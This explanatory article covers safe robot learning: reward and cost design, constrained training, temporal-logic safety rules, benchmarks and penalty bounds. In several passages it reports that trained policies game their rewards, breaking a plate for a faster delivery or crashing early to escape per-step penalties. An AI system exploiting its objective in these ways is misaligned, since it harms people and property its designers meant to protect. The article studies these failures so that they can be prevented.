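# Building Safety into Robot Learning Through Rewards, Constraints and Training Scenarios

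## How robots learn, and where safety can enter the training

In robot learning, a robot's behaviour comes from data instead of rules an engineer wrote by hand. The data may be recordings of a person doing the task or the results of the robot's own trial and error. Training normally aims at finishing the task. Safe robot learning also aims to avoid harm to people, property and the robot itself, both through the training and through guards added afterwards. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) defined safe reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error half of the field, as learning high-scoring behaviour in problems where performance must stay reasonable, or safety constraints must hold, "during the learning and/or deployment processes".

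CBS News reported in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) that start-ups were beginning to test humanoid robots in homes, though experts expected wider adoption to take years.

### How a robot learns to fetch a cup

Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm has to fetch a cup from a kitchen counter and set it on the table, and a plate stands between the gripper and the cup. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, such as the positions of the cup, the plate and the robot's joints, or a person walking past. The robot never observes the full state. It must use camera images and readings from its own joints to choose an *action*, the command sent to the motors for one short step. The *policy* is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into an action. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position until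 the cup stands on the table or time runs out. At ten commands a second, a twenty-second episode has 200 steps.

One way to obtain a policy is to copy a person. In *imitation learning* an operator steers the arm through the task many times while the robot records what it sensed and which command the operator gave. Training then adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the recorded commands. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write the quantity to minimise as the sum, over all recorded steps, of

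−log π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, l),

where π is the policy, aₜ the operator's action at step t, o₁…oₜ the observations so far and l the written instruction.

*Reinforcement learning* can do without the operator. The designer supplies a *reward*, a number for each step that measures progress on the task, and the training seeks a policy with a high *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

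The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The algorithm runs the policy for many episodes, works out which actions led to better returns than usual, and changes the network to make those actions more likely. To discover better actions, the robot has to explore, which means trying actions whose results are not yet known. The underlying problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action.

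Learning by trial and error takes many attempts. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) describes recent walking robots whose controllers learned from hundreds of thousands of episodes. Laboratories don't want to run that many on hardware, so most take place in a *simulator*, a program that computes how the robot and its surroundings would move and that can be reset after a fall.

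Current practice often combines these methods. A *pretrained* model has already learned from a large amount of varied data. *Fine-tuning* then trains it further on a specific task, either by copying more demonstrations or by reinforcement learning. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares these two approaches. For robot arms, the pretrained model is now typically a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions.

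Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *EXPO-FT*. Where such a model could not already do a task reasonably well, they fine-tuned it on human demonstrations until it succeeded in roughly 40% of attempts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on the physical robot, while a person stood by to take over the controls. The robot inserted a flower into a wine bottle, flipped an egg and struck a pool ball into a pocket. On every task, it succeeded in all 30 test attempts after an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data collected during reinforcement learning.

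### Why the broken plate does not count

The reward in those experiments was 1 when the robot completed the task and 0 otherwise. This saves the engineer a lot of work, and it is the natural reward for the cup robot too. But that reward would not depend on what happens to the plate.

Suppose the arm can reach straight across the counter, knocking the plate to the floor, and deliver the cup at step 100. Or it can go round the plate and deliver the cup at step 120. If γ is 1, both episodes have a return of 1, so training favours neither route. If γ is 0.99, the direct route has a return of 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, and the careful route 0.99¹²⁰, about 0.30. Training will now push the policy towards breaking the plate, even though the designer chose the discount factor only to encourage promptness.

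The same reward does protect the cup, since a smashed cup never arrives. But a reward for completing a task protects only what the task needs. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with a robot that moves a box across a room past a vase of water. They argued that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the others no weight, so the robot may cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage in the task. The scooping task of Dong and colleagues has the same limitation. Its reward rule checks by pixel colour that the raised scoop holds candy, and then that enough of it has left the scoop at the target container. The reward would still be 1 if some candy scattered over the table on the way.

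Demonstrations help somewhat, because most operators will steer around a plate without being told to. But the copying objective has no term for the plate either, so a small deviation from the operator's path can receive the same penalty in training whether or not it would make the robot hit the plate. Li and colleagues point out that errors compound over a long sequence of actions.

The obvious fix is to reduce the reward whenever a plate breaks. Amodei and colleagues accepted this for hazards the designer has thought of, then asked how to handle the others, such as a shorted socket or a damaged wall. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, adds the examples of scratched furniture and people the robot bumps into. A general penalty for changing the environment might cover these hazards, but it is hard to define. If the penalty grows with how much the kitchen differs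 from its starting state, the robot has a reason to stop anyone else from laying the table.

### Four places where safety can enter

Engineers can build safety into the objective, the situations the robot trains on, the rules for exploring during training, and a filter that acts at run time.

Changing the objective makes training account for broken plates. The designer can subtract a penalty from the reward, or can record harm as a separate *cost* and require its expected total to stay within a limit. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety. The strongest requires the system to satisfy a constraint at every step, the middle level requires it to do so with at least a stated probability, and the weakest only encourages compliance. The paper places both penalties and limits on expected total cost at the weakest level. A limit on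 expected cost belongs there because it restricts only the average. A robot that breaks no plates in 99 episodes and ten in the hundredth still meets a limit of 0.1 plates per episode.

A policy cannot learn from even a well-chosen penalty if the event it penalises never occurs in training. If every practice kitchen has a clear counter, the plate penalty is zero in every episode and the policy learns only to reach straight across. Safety therefore also depends on the choice of training situations. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rearranged the objects in their test environments at the start of each episode, so that a policy could not succeed by memorising one safe path. Designers can also deliberately include dangerous situations more often than they would occur by chance. A robot may still encounter a situation that nobody included.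 Amodei and colleagues imagined an office-cleaning robot that meets a pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap.

Rules for exploring govern what the robot may try while it is still learning. Standard exploration methods choose some actions at random and are, as García and Fernández put it, blind to the risk of actions. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced tools built by Ray and colleagues, gave the example of a factory arm that flails at the start of training and could hit somebody nearby. A barrier solves that problem. In other cases, an engineer can program an override, such as one that makes a learning helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this worked well when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them, which is more likely with a helicopter than with a robot in a kitchen. A human supervisor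 can also intervene. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, the operator could override the policy with a hand controller at any step, and the corrections became training data. The stated purpose was faster learning, but the same arrangement could also prevent damage.

A *runtime filter* is a separate component that checks the policy's actions while the robot operates and corrects those it classifies as dangerous. For the cup robot, it might limit the arm's speed whenever a person is within reach. It can work without changing the policy, which makes it the natural alternative to the other three.

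These places can overlap. Daneshmand and colleagues use a recovery controller that takes over whenever a walking robot leaves a region the designer has marked as safe, and steers it back to an upright stance. The controller is a rule for exploring during training, but they assume it stays on afterward, when it acts as a runtime filter.

### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

A robot can be safe during training and dangerous afterwards, or dangerous during training and safe afterwards. If the cup robot trains entirely in a simulator and is rewarded only for delivery, it breaks no real plates in training but may break one when it starts work in a house. If it trains in a laboratory kitchen with a well-judged penalty for breaking plates, it may break several hundred while learning to avoid them. Brunke and colleagues ask for safety both in the finished policy, because people will work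 beside the robot, and during learning, because broken hardware is expensive.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) measures the difference. In one of its tasks, driving onto grass counts as unsafe. A strong standard algorithm that learned by acting directly in the environment spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best return. It still touched the grass after training, because its reward was for return and not for staying off the grass. Methods that trained inside a learned simulator had no unsafe steps during training because their policies never acted in the real environment, so this result is not evidence of how those policies behave once they do. Learning without new trials can still involve harm. Daneshmand and colleagues observe that training on a fixed set of recordings adds no falls, but that collecting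 the recordings may have involved failures.

Daneshmand and colleagues counted falls throughout training and reported the final reward separately. With the recovery controller in place, and a correction to keep its actions from distorting what the policy learns, their method had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer training falls than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on three simulated walking robots. Final reward was as good or better. These results depend on a working recovery controller, which they had to train beforehand for each robot. On one robot, 8.7% of the controller's interventions still ended in a fall. They also tested the finished policy with the controller switched off, which is necessary to tell how much of the safety comes from the policy itself.

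When nearly all training took place in simulators, harm during learning was mostly a theoretical worry. Ray and colleagues expected this to change because human behaviour is hard to simulate, so robots that deal with people would have to learn in the real world. The results of Dong and colleagues suggest another reason for the shift. If twenty minutes of training on the real robot is enough, there is less need to build a simulator for the task.

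### Where these ideas came from

Constrained Markov decision processes were developed before researchers became interested in applying them to robots. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, considered a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and looked for the policy that minimises one cost while keeping the others within limits. These objectives come from operations research, particularly the study of communication networks. The *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* explains that all calls in the old telephone system made the same demands, while each application in newer networks needs its own bandwidth and tolerates its own delay and loss, which makes deciding whether to admit a call much more complex. The formalism does not depend on which quantity is limited, so later researchers could use it to limit collisions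 instead of delays.

Much of the subject's current vocabulary comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei and colleagues used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five research problems, sorted by what had gone wrong. Side effects, such as knocking over a vase, come from a wrong objective. Unsafe exploration comes from the learning process and can occur even when the objective is right. A robot may reasonably experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues considered safe exploration the most studied of the five problems.

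Three years later, Safety Gym gave researchers a way to measure that problem. It offered three simulated robots that move to a goal, press buttons or push a box among fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving obstacles. Each environment reports a reward for the task and a separate cost, which by default is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues proposed judging an algorithm by the final policy's return and cost, and by the average cost over the whole of training. They also included algorithms that ignored cost, to show that performing a task well does not ensure safe behaviour.

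Ray and colleagues wanted Altman's constrained form to become the standard for the field, but they also reported the main objection to it. Somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake there produces an unsafe robot just as a mistake in the reward does, so the constraint may only move the difficulty from the reward to the cost function. They replied that prohibitions are easier to reuse across tasks than goals are. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, whereas a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building. They offered this as a conjecture, and it assumes that someone can express the prohibition as a number.

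## Writing a hazard down as a cost the robot can learn from

To turn "do not break things" into a cost that an algorithm can optimise, someone has to choose a quantity that a sensor or simulator can measure, then decide how much of it is acceptable and whether a severe violation should count for more than a slight one.

### A flag or a distance

The simplest cost is a yes/no flag, which is the default in Safety Gym. For the cup robot, the flag could be 1 whenever the arm touches the plate. Flags are easy to program and remain common. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses them for speeding, for leaving the permitted area and for touching the ground with a restricted limb. Its height constraint and some of its hazard zones instead use a graded cost, which grows as the robot goes further past the limit.

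A flag has the same value when the gripper is a millimetre from the plate as when it is across the room, so it gives the policy no warning before contact. A signal that rarely changes can also make training unstable. In one experiment in *COP-Q* (2026), the safety signal recorded only whether a simulated robot was still upright. Training became unstable on a hopping robot and a humanoid, and the method was no safer than a simpler one. This was partly because of how the method combines several estimates of future safety, so other algorithms may be less affected.

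A *safety margin* also covers the near misses. It is a signed distance from a violation, positive when safe and negative when the robot has broken a limit. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, a method for fine-tuning vision-language-action models, define the margin for a simulated car as

ℓ(s) = d(s) − 0.3,

where d(s) is the distance from the car to the nearest obstacle in state s and 0.3 is the required clearance. A cost follows from the margin as c(s) = max(−ℓ(s), 0). If the cup robot must keep 5 cm from the plate, a gripper 12 cm away has a margin of 7 and a cost of 0. At 3 cm the margin is −2 and the cost 2. But the cost is also 0 at 6 cm, so this conversion discards the early warning. Some training methods therefore use the margin directly.

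### A requirement over a whole episode

A margin describes one moment, but many safety rules connect events at different times. For instance, if the gripper opens, the cup should be standing on something within two seconds. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. Its formulas combine inequalities using "not", "and", "or" and operators that refer to a time interval. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) uses two of these operators, F for "eventually" (at some time in the interval) and G for "always" (at every time in it).

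Take the rule that the plate must never be 5 mm or more from where it started. If d(t) is its displacement at time t and T is the end of the episode, the rule is

G[0,T] ( d(t) < 5 mm ).

An STL formula also has a *robustness* value. As *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) explains, a positive value means that the episode satisfies the formula, and the size shows how strongly the episode satisfies or violates it. Here the margin at each step is 5 − d(t), and "always" takes the smallest margin in the episode. Suppose the plate's displacement over five steps is 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3 mm. The margins are 5, 5, 3, 2 and 2, so the robustness is 2. If the arm shoves the plate 9 mm at any step, the robustness is −4, even if the displacement is 0 at every other step. "Eventually" takes the largest margin instead. "And" takes the smaller of its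 two parts' robustness values, and "or" takes the larger.

Reinforcement learning needs feedback during the episode, but robustness depends on the whole episode. If the smallest margin so far is 2 mm, the final robustness could be 2 mm or anything lower. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) deals with this by computing the interval of values that remain possible. Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues (2025) isolate the part of robustness that future movements can affect in *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic*. In simulation, a controller that planned with this part did better than one that used ordinary robustness.

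### Where the limits come from

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a library of STL rules for robot arms working at tables and in kitchens. The team used it to score recorded episodes from two existing simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, mainly to judge finished policies. They also used the scores as training data to fine-tune one model. The library covers eight kinds of constraint, four of which appear below. A "bystander" is an object that the task gives the robot no reason to move.

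| Quantity | Limit | Source of the limit | Severe anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people | 400 N |
| Displacement of a bystander | 5 mm | The line between touching and pushing, with an earlier benchmark as precedent | 10 mm |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° | A cautious stand-in for spilling | 30° |
| Joint torque | 87 N·m | The rating of the first four joints of a Franka Panda arm | 174 N·m |

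Fan and colleagues require each limit to come from a physical reference, a safety standard, a hardware limit or an earlier benchmark. They do not allow limits based on the models under test, because the robots' existing behavior could then pass even if it were unsafe.

Some of these sources fit better than others. The 200 N figure comes from limits on the force a robot may apply to parts of the human body, but the simulated scenes contain no people, and those limits are a poor guide to how much force a wine glass can withstand. The library includes a 50 N version for fragile objects, but the main score leaves it out. The 87 N·m torque limit is a real hardware rating, but it is lenient for the wrist joints, which are rated at 12 N·m. No recorded episode came near 87 N·m, so a training cost based on that limit would have been zero throughout and had no effect on what the policy learned.

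The choice of force limit strongly affects how many episodes pass the safety rules. On RoboCasa-365, an average of 49.1% of episodes satisfied every applicable rule, but this falls to 26.3% with a limit of 100 N and rises to 76.8% with a limit of 500 N. A policy trained under the stricter limit would have to avoid many contacts that the looser one permits.

Justifying a safety limit can be harder than programming it. Fan and colleagues tried adding a cap on twisting loads, such as those from levering at a drawer. This took about 35 lines of code and registry entries, and rescoring 600 episodes took 1.3 seconds. But their proposed limit of 87 came from the joints' rating, which does not apply to external loads on the arm's body. They found no better source for the limit, so they left the rule out of the score.

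### Why 201 N and 500 N should not count alike

A flag with a 200 N limit treats a contact of 201 N and an impact of 500 N as the same event. If a policy cannot avoid contact entirely, it then has no reason to make the contact gentler. Fan and colleagues therefore give each violation a severity between 0 and 1:

severity = min( 1, max(0, −ρ) / |s − τ| ),

where ρ is the robustness, τ the limit and s the *severe anchor*, the value at which the score reaches its maximum. A 300 N contact has a robustness of 200 − 300 = −100. The distance from limit to anchor is 400 − 200 = 200, so the severity is 100/200 = 0.5. A contact of 201 N scores 0.005, and one of 500 N scores the full 1. An episode's score is the severity of its worst violation.

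The scale allows comparisons between newtons and millimetres, but events with the same score are not necessarily equally harmful. Nudging a plate 7.5 mm, for example, also scores 0.5. Fan and colleagues say that an anchor marks only a clear violation of its own rule. For the force anchor, they use the ISO specification's factor of two between brief and sustained contact with a person, and they call this a heuristic.

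How a cost adds up over time can matter as much as how it grades a single step. On LIBERO, when an episode broke the force limit, the longest stretch above it typically lasted one control step, or a twentieth of a second. A bystander object that was displaced typically stayed that way for 42 steps. Counting 1 for every step in violation would therefore give a total of 1 for a 500 N blow and 42 for a plate pushed 6 mm. Grading each step by severity and keeping only the worst gives 1 for the blow and 0.2 for the plate, which is closer to what most people would want. However, this method adds nothing for a second blow.

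### When the task requires breaking the rule

Some rules should hold only during part of an episode. The tilt rule applies while the robot is carrying something:

G[0,T] ( carrying(t) ⇒ tilt(t) < 15° ),

where ⇒ means "if … then". The robustness of such a statement is the larger of two numbers: the margin of the "then" part, and the margin of the "if" part with its sign reversed. When the robot carries nothing, the second number is positive and the rule holds automatically.

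Mixing units in this way can distort the score. Fan and colleagues record yes/no events as 0 or 1 with a threshold of 0.5, so if "carrying" is handled the same way, its margin is never more than 0.5 from zero. For a carried cup tilted by 40°, the formula takes the larger of −0.5 and −25, which is −0.5. A tilt of 16° gets the same value, so every spill would get a low severity score. The published averages suggest that this happened. On RoboCasa-365, relaxing the tilt limit from 15° to 30° raised the share of safe episodes from 49.1% to 53.0%, but average severity only fell from 0.251 to 0.250.

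Other tasks can only be completed by breaking the rule. Sliding a wine bottle into a rack requires tilting it about 60°. If the tilt rule stayed active, every success would count as a violation, and a policy trained on that cost might learn to leave the bottle on the table. Fan and colleagues avoid this by attaching descriptive tags to tasks and objects. Each rule lists the tags required for it to apply and the tags that switch it off. For example, the displacement rule does not apply to opening a drawer, and the tilt rule does not apply to a sealed carton.

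Exclusions can also be too broad, because they last for the whole episode. In one task the robot turns on a stove and then places a moka pot on it. Because the robot has to turn the knob, the displacement rule is switched off, so it also doesn't cover objects the robot might knock over while carrying the pot. It is also not always clear whether a task requires breaking a rule. When robots moved an object from a drawer to the counter, every tested model broke a rule each time it succeeded. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the robots could have succeeded more gently.

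### Costs without hand labels

A simulator can report every force and position, but a robot in a house may have little more than camera images. Labelling each frame by hand takes too long. Labelling each episode once takes much less work, but *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) points out that such a label shows only that a violation occurred, not which earlier decisions contributed to it. *TraCeS* (2025) uses accept/reject labels on whole episodes or their opening portions to learn to assign responsibility to individual steps.

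Tayal and Nambi use a vision-language model to score hazards in detail. For a small wheeled robot, the model scores each camera frame from 0 to 1 on five questions: how close the nearest obstacle is (weight 5), whether the robot is heading for it (4), whether the robot is touching it (5), whether part of it is out of view (2), and how little room is left to manoeuvre (3). If the scores are 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0.3, the weighted sum is 3 + 2.4 + 1.5 + 0 + 0.9 = 7.8 out of a possible 19.

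That sum, S, still has no natural dividing line between safe and unsafe. To find one, Tayal and Nambi take one yes/no safety label per episode, apply it to every frame in that episode, and fit two numbers a and b so that

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aS + b)).

The margin is −(aS + b), which is zero where the estimated probability is one half. If a were 0.5 and b were −5, the frame above would have a margin of 1.1, which is on the safe side of zero.

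The resulting signal is noisy. Even the calm opening seconds of an episode that ends in a collision are labeled "unsafe". In a test on the wheeled robot near obstacles, where true distances were available, ranking frames with the original questions rated an unsafe frame as riskier than a safe one only about 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After a larger model examined misranked pairs and proposed two more questions, accuracy rose to 61%.

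To test whether the margin still works better than a flag, Tayal and Nambi replaced it with +1 on safe frames and −5 on collision and kept the rest of the training method the same. They count an episode as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without a violation.

| Simulated task | Success, flag | Success, rubric | Cost, flag | Cost, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav (wheeled robot) | 0.31 | 0.54 | 2.80 | 6.90 |
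| Safety-CHORES Nav (household navigation) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch (household fetching) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach (robot arm) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 3.50 |

The rubric produced many more clean successes on TurtleBot-Nav, but average cost also rose from 2.80 to 6.90, so the episodes that went wrong must have done so for longer or more often. The robot arm results had the same trade-off. Tayal and Nambi explain that a flag gives no information away from the collision boundary, so with one their method switches too early to avoiding danger and makes less progress. Somebody who cares mainly about collisions might still prefer the flag on those two tasks. The rubric did better on both measures only in household navigation, where the gain in success was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. In household fetching, the flag had the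 higher success rate.

This experiment changes two things at once, because the rubric is both graded and estimated from images. The simulated car results give some idea of how much the estimation hurts performance. Training on the true distance gave a success rate of 0.38 and a cost of 1.13, compared with 0.32 and 1.30 for the rubric.

### Limits inferred from demonstrations

People often follow safety rules they never state. If an operator repeatedly takes the long way round the counter, there is probably something to avoid on the short way. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as using records of experts' behaviour to infer the implicit constraints they respect.

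*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) alternates between two steps. The first trains a policy to maximise a known reward while keeping its expected cost under a limit. The second adjusts the cost function to make the policies trained so far as costly as possible, while keeping the expert's average cost within the limit. The cup robot would first reach straight across the counter. Since the operator never does this, the second step raises the cost there, and the next policy has to find another way. The paper also applies the method to recordings of highway traffic, where it learned which combinations of speed and distance to the vehicle ahead to treat as costly.

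The repeated training can itself involve violations if it takes place on a real robot. Another family of methods avoids repeated training by using the mathematics of optimal paths. If a demonstrator could have taken a better path by passing closer to an obstacle but didn't, these methods infer that a limit prevented it. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to video with depth measurements. The method tracks points on objects and infers minimum distances and required orientations, for instance from a person turning a hammer and inserting it. When a distance limit affects the path, the inferred limit equals the closest approach in the demonstrations. If nobody came within 8 cm of a plate, the robot will keep 8 cm away, even if 3 cm would have been safe.

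Such methods usually need exact equations of motion. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn an approximate model of the motion from the demonstrations. They use it to simulate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward, so nobody has to carry that behaviour out, and treat the expert's failure to choose it as evidence that it was unsafe. A designer can also ask for more useful demonstrations. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose the start and goal of each new demonstration to reveal as much as possible about the unknown constraint. On a seven-joint arm, this method located a forbidden region with fewer errors than random choices did.

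This assumes that the demonstrators are nearly optimal. An operator who avoids the left side of the counter out of habit may teach the robot that the left side is dangerous. Gaurav and colleagues expect their method to make this kind of mistake, and note that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. Demonstrations also contain no evidence about hazards that nobody had to avoid.

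### Hazards that are hard to write down

A convenient measurement can be a poor proxy for harm. A 15° tilt, for example, may spill a full cup but not one that is a quarter full. Scoring actual spills, heat damage or closeness to people would require signals that Fan and colleagues did not record. Simulation can supply some of these signals. OopsieVerse, a benchmark they compare with their own, converts contact force, temperature change and contact with liquids into damage to each object, though somebody has to set the damage parameters by hand. Even the simple measurements are harder to make on physical robots. When the team tried a low-cost arm without calibrated force sensing, they had to drop the force and torque rules and judge slips and displaced objects from video.

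Human discomfort is even harder to express as a cost because it depends on the person. A gripper that sweeps past someone's face may make them uncomfortable without touching anything or exceeding a force limit. Fan and colleagues computed the speed, acceleration and jerkiness of the robot's hand, but left them out of the safety score because the recordings lacked the context needed to judge whether a fast movement was a definite risk, such as how near a person was.

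Some harm happens after the episode ends. The cup robot may succeed by leaving the cup at the very edge of the table, where a child knocks it off an hour later. A designer can penalise the visible warning sign, and one of Tayal and Nambi's rubrics for household scenes checks whether the robot has destabilised a precariously placed object. Wear often has no such warning sign. A robot that pushes a cupboard door shut with 190 N stays under the limit in every episode, but the hinge may still give way after a year.

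## Penalising unsafe behaviour in the reward, and how large the penalty must be

The simplest way to train with a cost is to subtract it from the reward. If r is the task reward at a step and c the cost, the robot trains on

r − p·c,

where p is a fixed weight that the designer chooses. The rest of the training stays the same, so this works with any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

For the cup robot, let the cost be 1 at the step when the plate breaks and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the direct route had a return of 0.366 and the careful route 0.299. If the plate breaks at step 60, discounting shrinks the penalty p to 0.99⁶⁰p, or 0.547p. For the careful route to have the higher return, 0.366 − 0.547p must be less than 0.299, so p must be more than about 0.12.

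This calculation requires the returns of both routes, which a designer seldom knows before training. Several researchers have therefore looked for a penalty large enough no matter how much the robot might gain by being unsafe.

### A bound based on the time to failure

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derived such a penalty in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. The engineer first lists the states that count as violations. Some other states are not violations yet but will lead to one whatever the robot does. The paper's example is a car that has not touched a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop. For the cup robot, it might be a plate that has begun to tip over the edge of the counter.

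They assume that a violation follows within H steps of entering any doomed state. For the car, H is the time it takes to brake to a halt. After a violation, the robot stays in the violating state and receives −C at every step.

Suppose the task reward always lies between r_min and r_max. An action that leads to a doomed state can earn at most r_max for H steps, followed by −C forever. Its return is therefore at most

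[ r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ ] / (1 − γ).

A safe action leaves the robot somewhere it can avoid violations forever. Even if it earns only r_min at each step, its return is r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is better if this exceeds the first expression. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1, this simplifies to C > 1/γᴴ − 1. The table gives the results for γ = 0.99. The last column gives the equivalent single penalty, since a reward of −C at every step forever adds up to −C/(1 − γ) after discounting.

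| Steps to violation (H) | Time at ten steps a second | C must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 second | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 50 seconds | 151 | about 15,100 |

The required penalty grows exponentially with H because discounting shrinks a late penalty much more than the rewards that come before it. The bound also covers the worst case, in which a robot that cannot avoid failure earns the maximum reward until it fails and a safe robot earns the minimum forever. Most tasks are less extreme. A single penalty of 0.12 was enough to protect the plate, whereas the general bound is 11 even when H is only 10.

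The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that the engineer's list of violations is complete. It also applies only to an optimal policy for the penalised reward, which training may not find.

In practice, the robot has to learn how its actions change the world. Thomas and colleagues extended the guarantee to a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states. If the set always includes the true next state and the robot plans for the worst one, then any action whose worst-case return is at least r_min/(1 − γ) is safe. But planning for the worst state made their robots too cautious to explore, so the experiments used the average prediction instead, which the proof does not cover.

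Those experiments used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a running cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. An episode ended in a violation if the robot fell over or, for the cheetah, if its head touched the ground. The algorithm looked ahead ten steps and recalculated C from the rewards it had observed. Its returns were similar to or better than those of earlier safe-learning methods, with a fraction of the violations during training. When Thomas and colleagues set C by hand instead, larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but rewards rose more slowly.

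Later work identified another gap between this algorithm and the proof. The algorithm builds on soft actor-critic, a standard method that adds a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues proved in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) that no finite penalty makes a policy trained with this bonus completely safe, because every action keeps some probability. But if the penalty is above a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action is always safe. An engineer can therefore train with the bonus and then have the robot always take the most likely action. The threshold depends on the size of the bonus, so a larger bonus may require a larger penalty.

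### When any larger penalty also works

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) gave conditions under which a penalty makes a robot safe without spoiling its performance. They proved that, under these conditions, every penalty above a finite threshold produces the best safe policy for the original task. A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so raising the penalty further only lowers the return of policies that do fail.

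The theorem requires deterministic motion, bounded rewards and a limit on how long the robot can delay an unavoidable failure. The robot must also start in the safe set, the set of states from which it can avoid failure forever.

In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf has a deliberately bad reward of −1 per unit of time on the shelf, 0 at the far end and +1 per unit of time while falling. The robot can cross the shelf in five units of time, and rewards lose about 63% of their weight with each unit. To make falling worse than crossing, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed about 4.4 if a fall lasts one unit, and about 295 if it lasts five. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest sign of an unavoidable failure. In the kitchen, that would mean applying the penalty when the plate tips over the edge instead of when it hits the floor.

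The required penalty also depends on the task reward. In a second example, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 for holding the intended orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. Designers often use rewards that give more guidance, so Massiani and colleagues tried rewarding the satellite for being near the right distance, whatever its speed. The penalty then had to be 111, because the satellite could collect rewards while moving too fast to avoid failure. When they instead subtracted reward for fuel use and high speeds, some safe manoeuvres lost a lot of reward, and the penalty had to be at least 136.

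These results do not carry over directly to robots trained with neural networks. The proof treats the values of safe and doomed states as independent, but lowering a network's estimate for a doomed state may also lower its estimates for similar safe states. Massiani and colleagues left open whether a finite penalty is enough in that case. They also showed that a fixed penalty is poorly suited to tasks where the designer will accept some risk, since even with the best penalty, policies that take too much risk may earn the same return as acceptable ones.

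### Crashing to escape a step cost

Designers often subtract a small amount from a robot's reward at every step so that it finishes quickly. If a violation ends the episode, it also ends those deductions. Suppose the cup robot loses 0.05 per step and receives 1 for delivery, with no discounting. The careful route takes 120 steps and has a return of 1 − 6 = −5. If breaking the plate at step 20 incurs a penalty of p and ends the episode, the return is −1 − p. Training will favour breaking the plate unless p is more than 4.

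Without the step cost, ending the episode would have discouraged the robot from breaking the plate, because the robot would have lost the reward for the cup. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) points out that penalties can give a policy a reason to end the episode as soon as possible, and bonuses can give it a reason to keep going.

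Something similar may have happened in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), where a simulated arm had to reach a goal among pillars. Each step carried a penalty of 0.05 plus a penalty for distance from the goal. In preliminary runs, hitting a pillar ended the episode, and a policy trained without the paper's extra safety term ended up colliding 100% of the time, probably because crashing early avoided the remaining penalties. The researchers then let the arm pass through the pillars and penalised every step it spent inside one.

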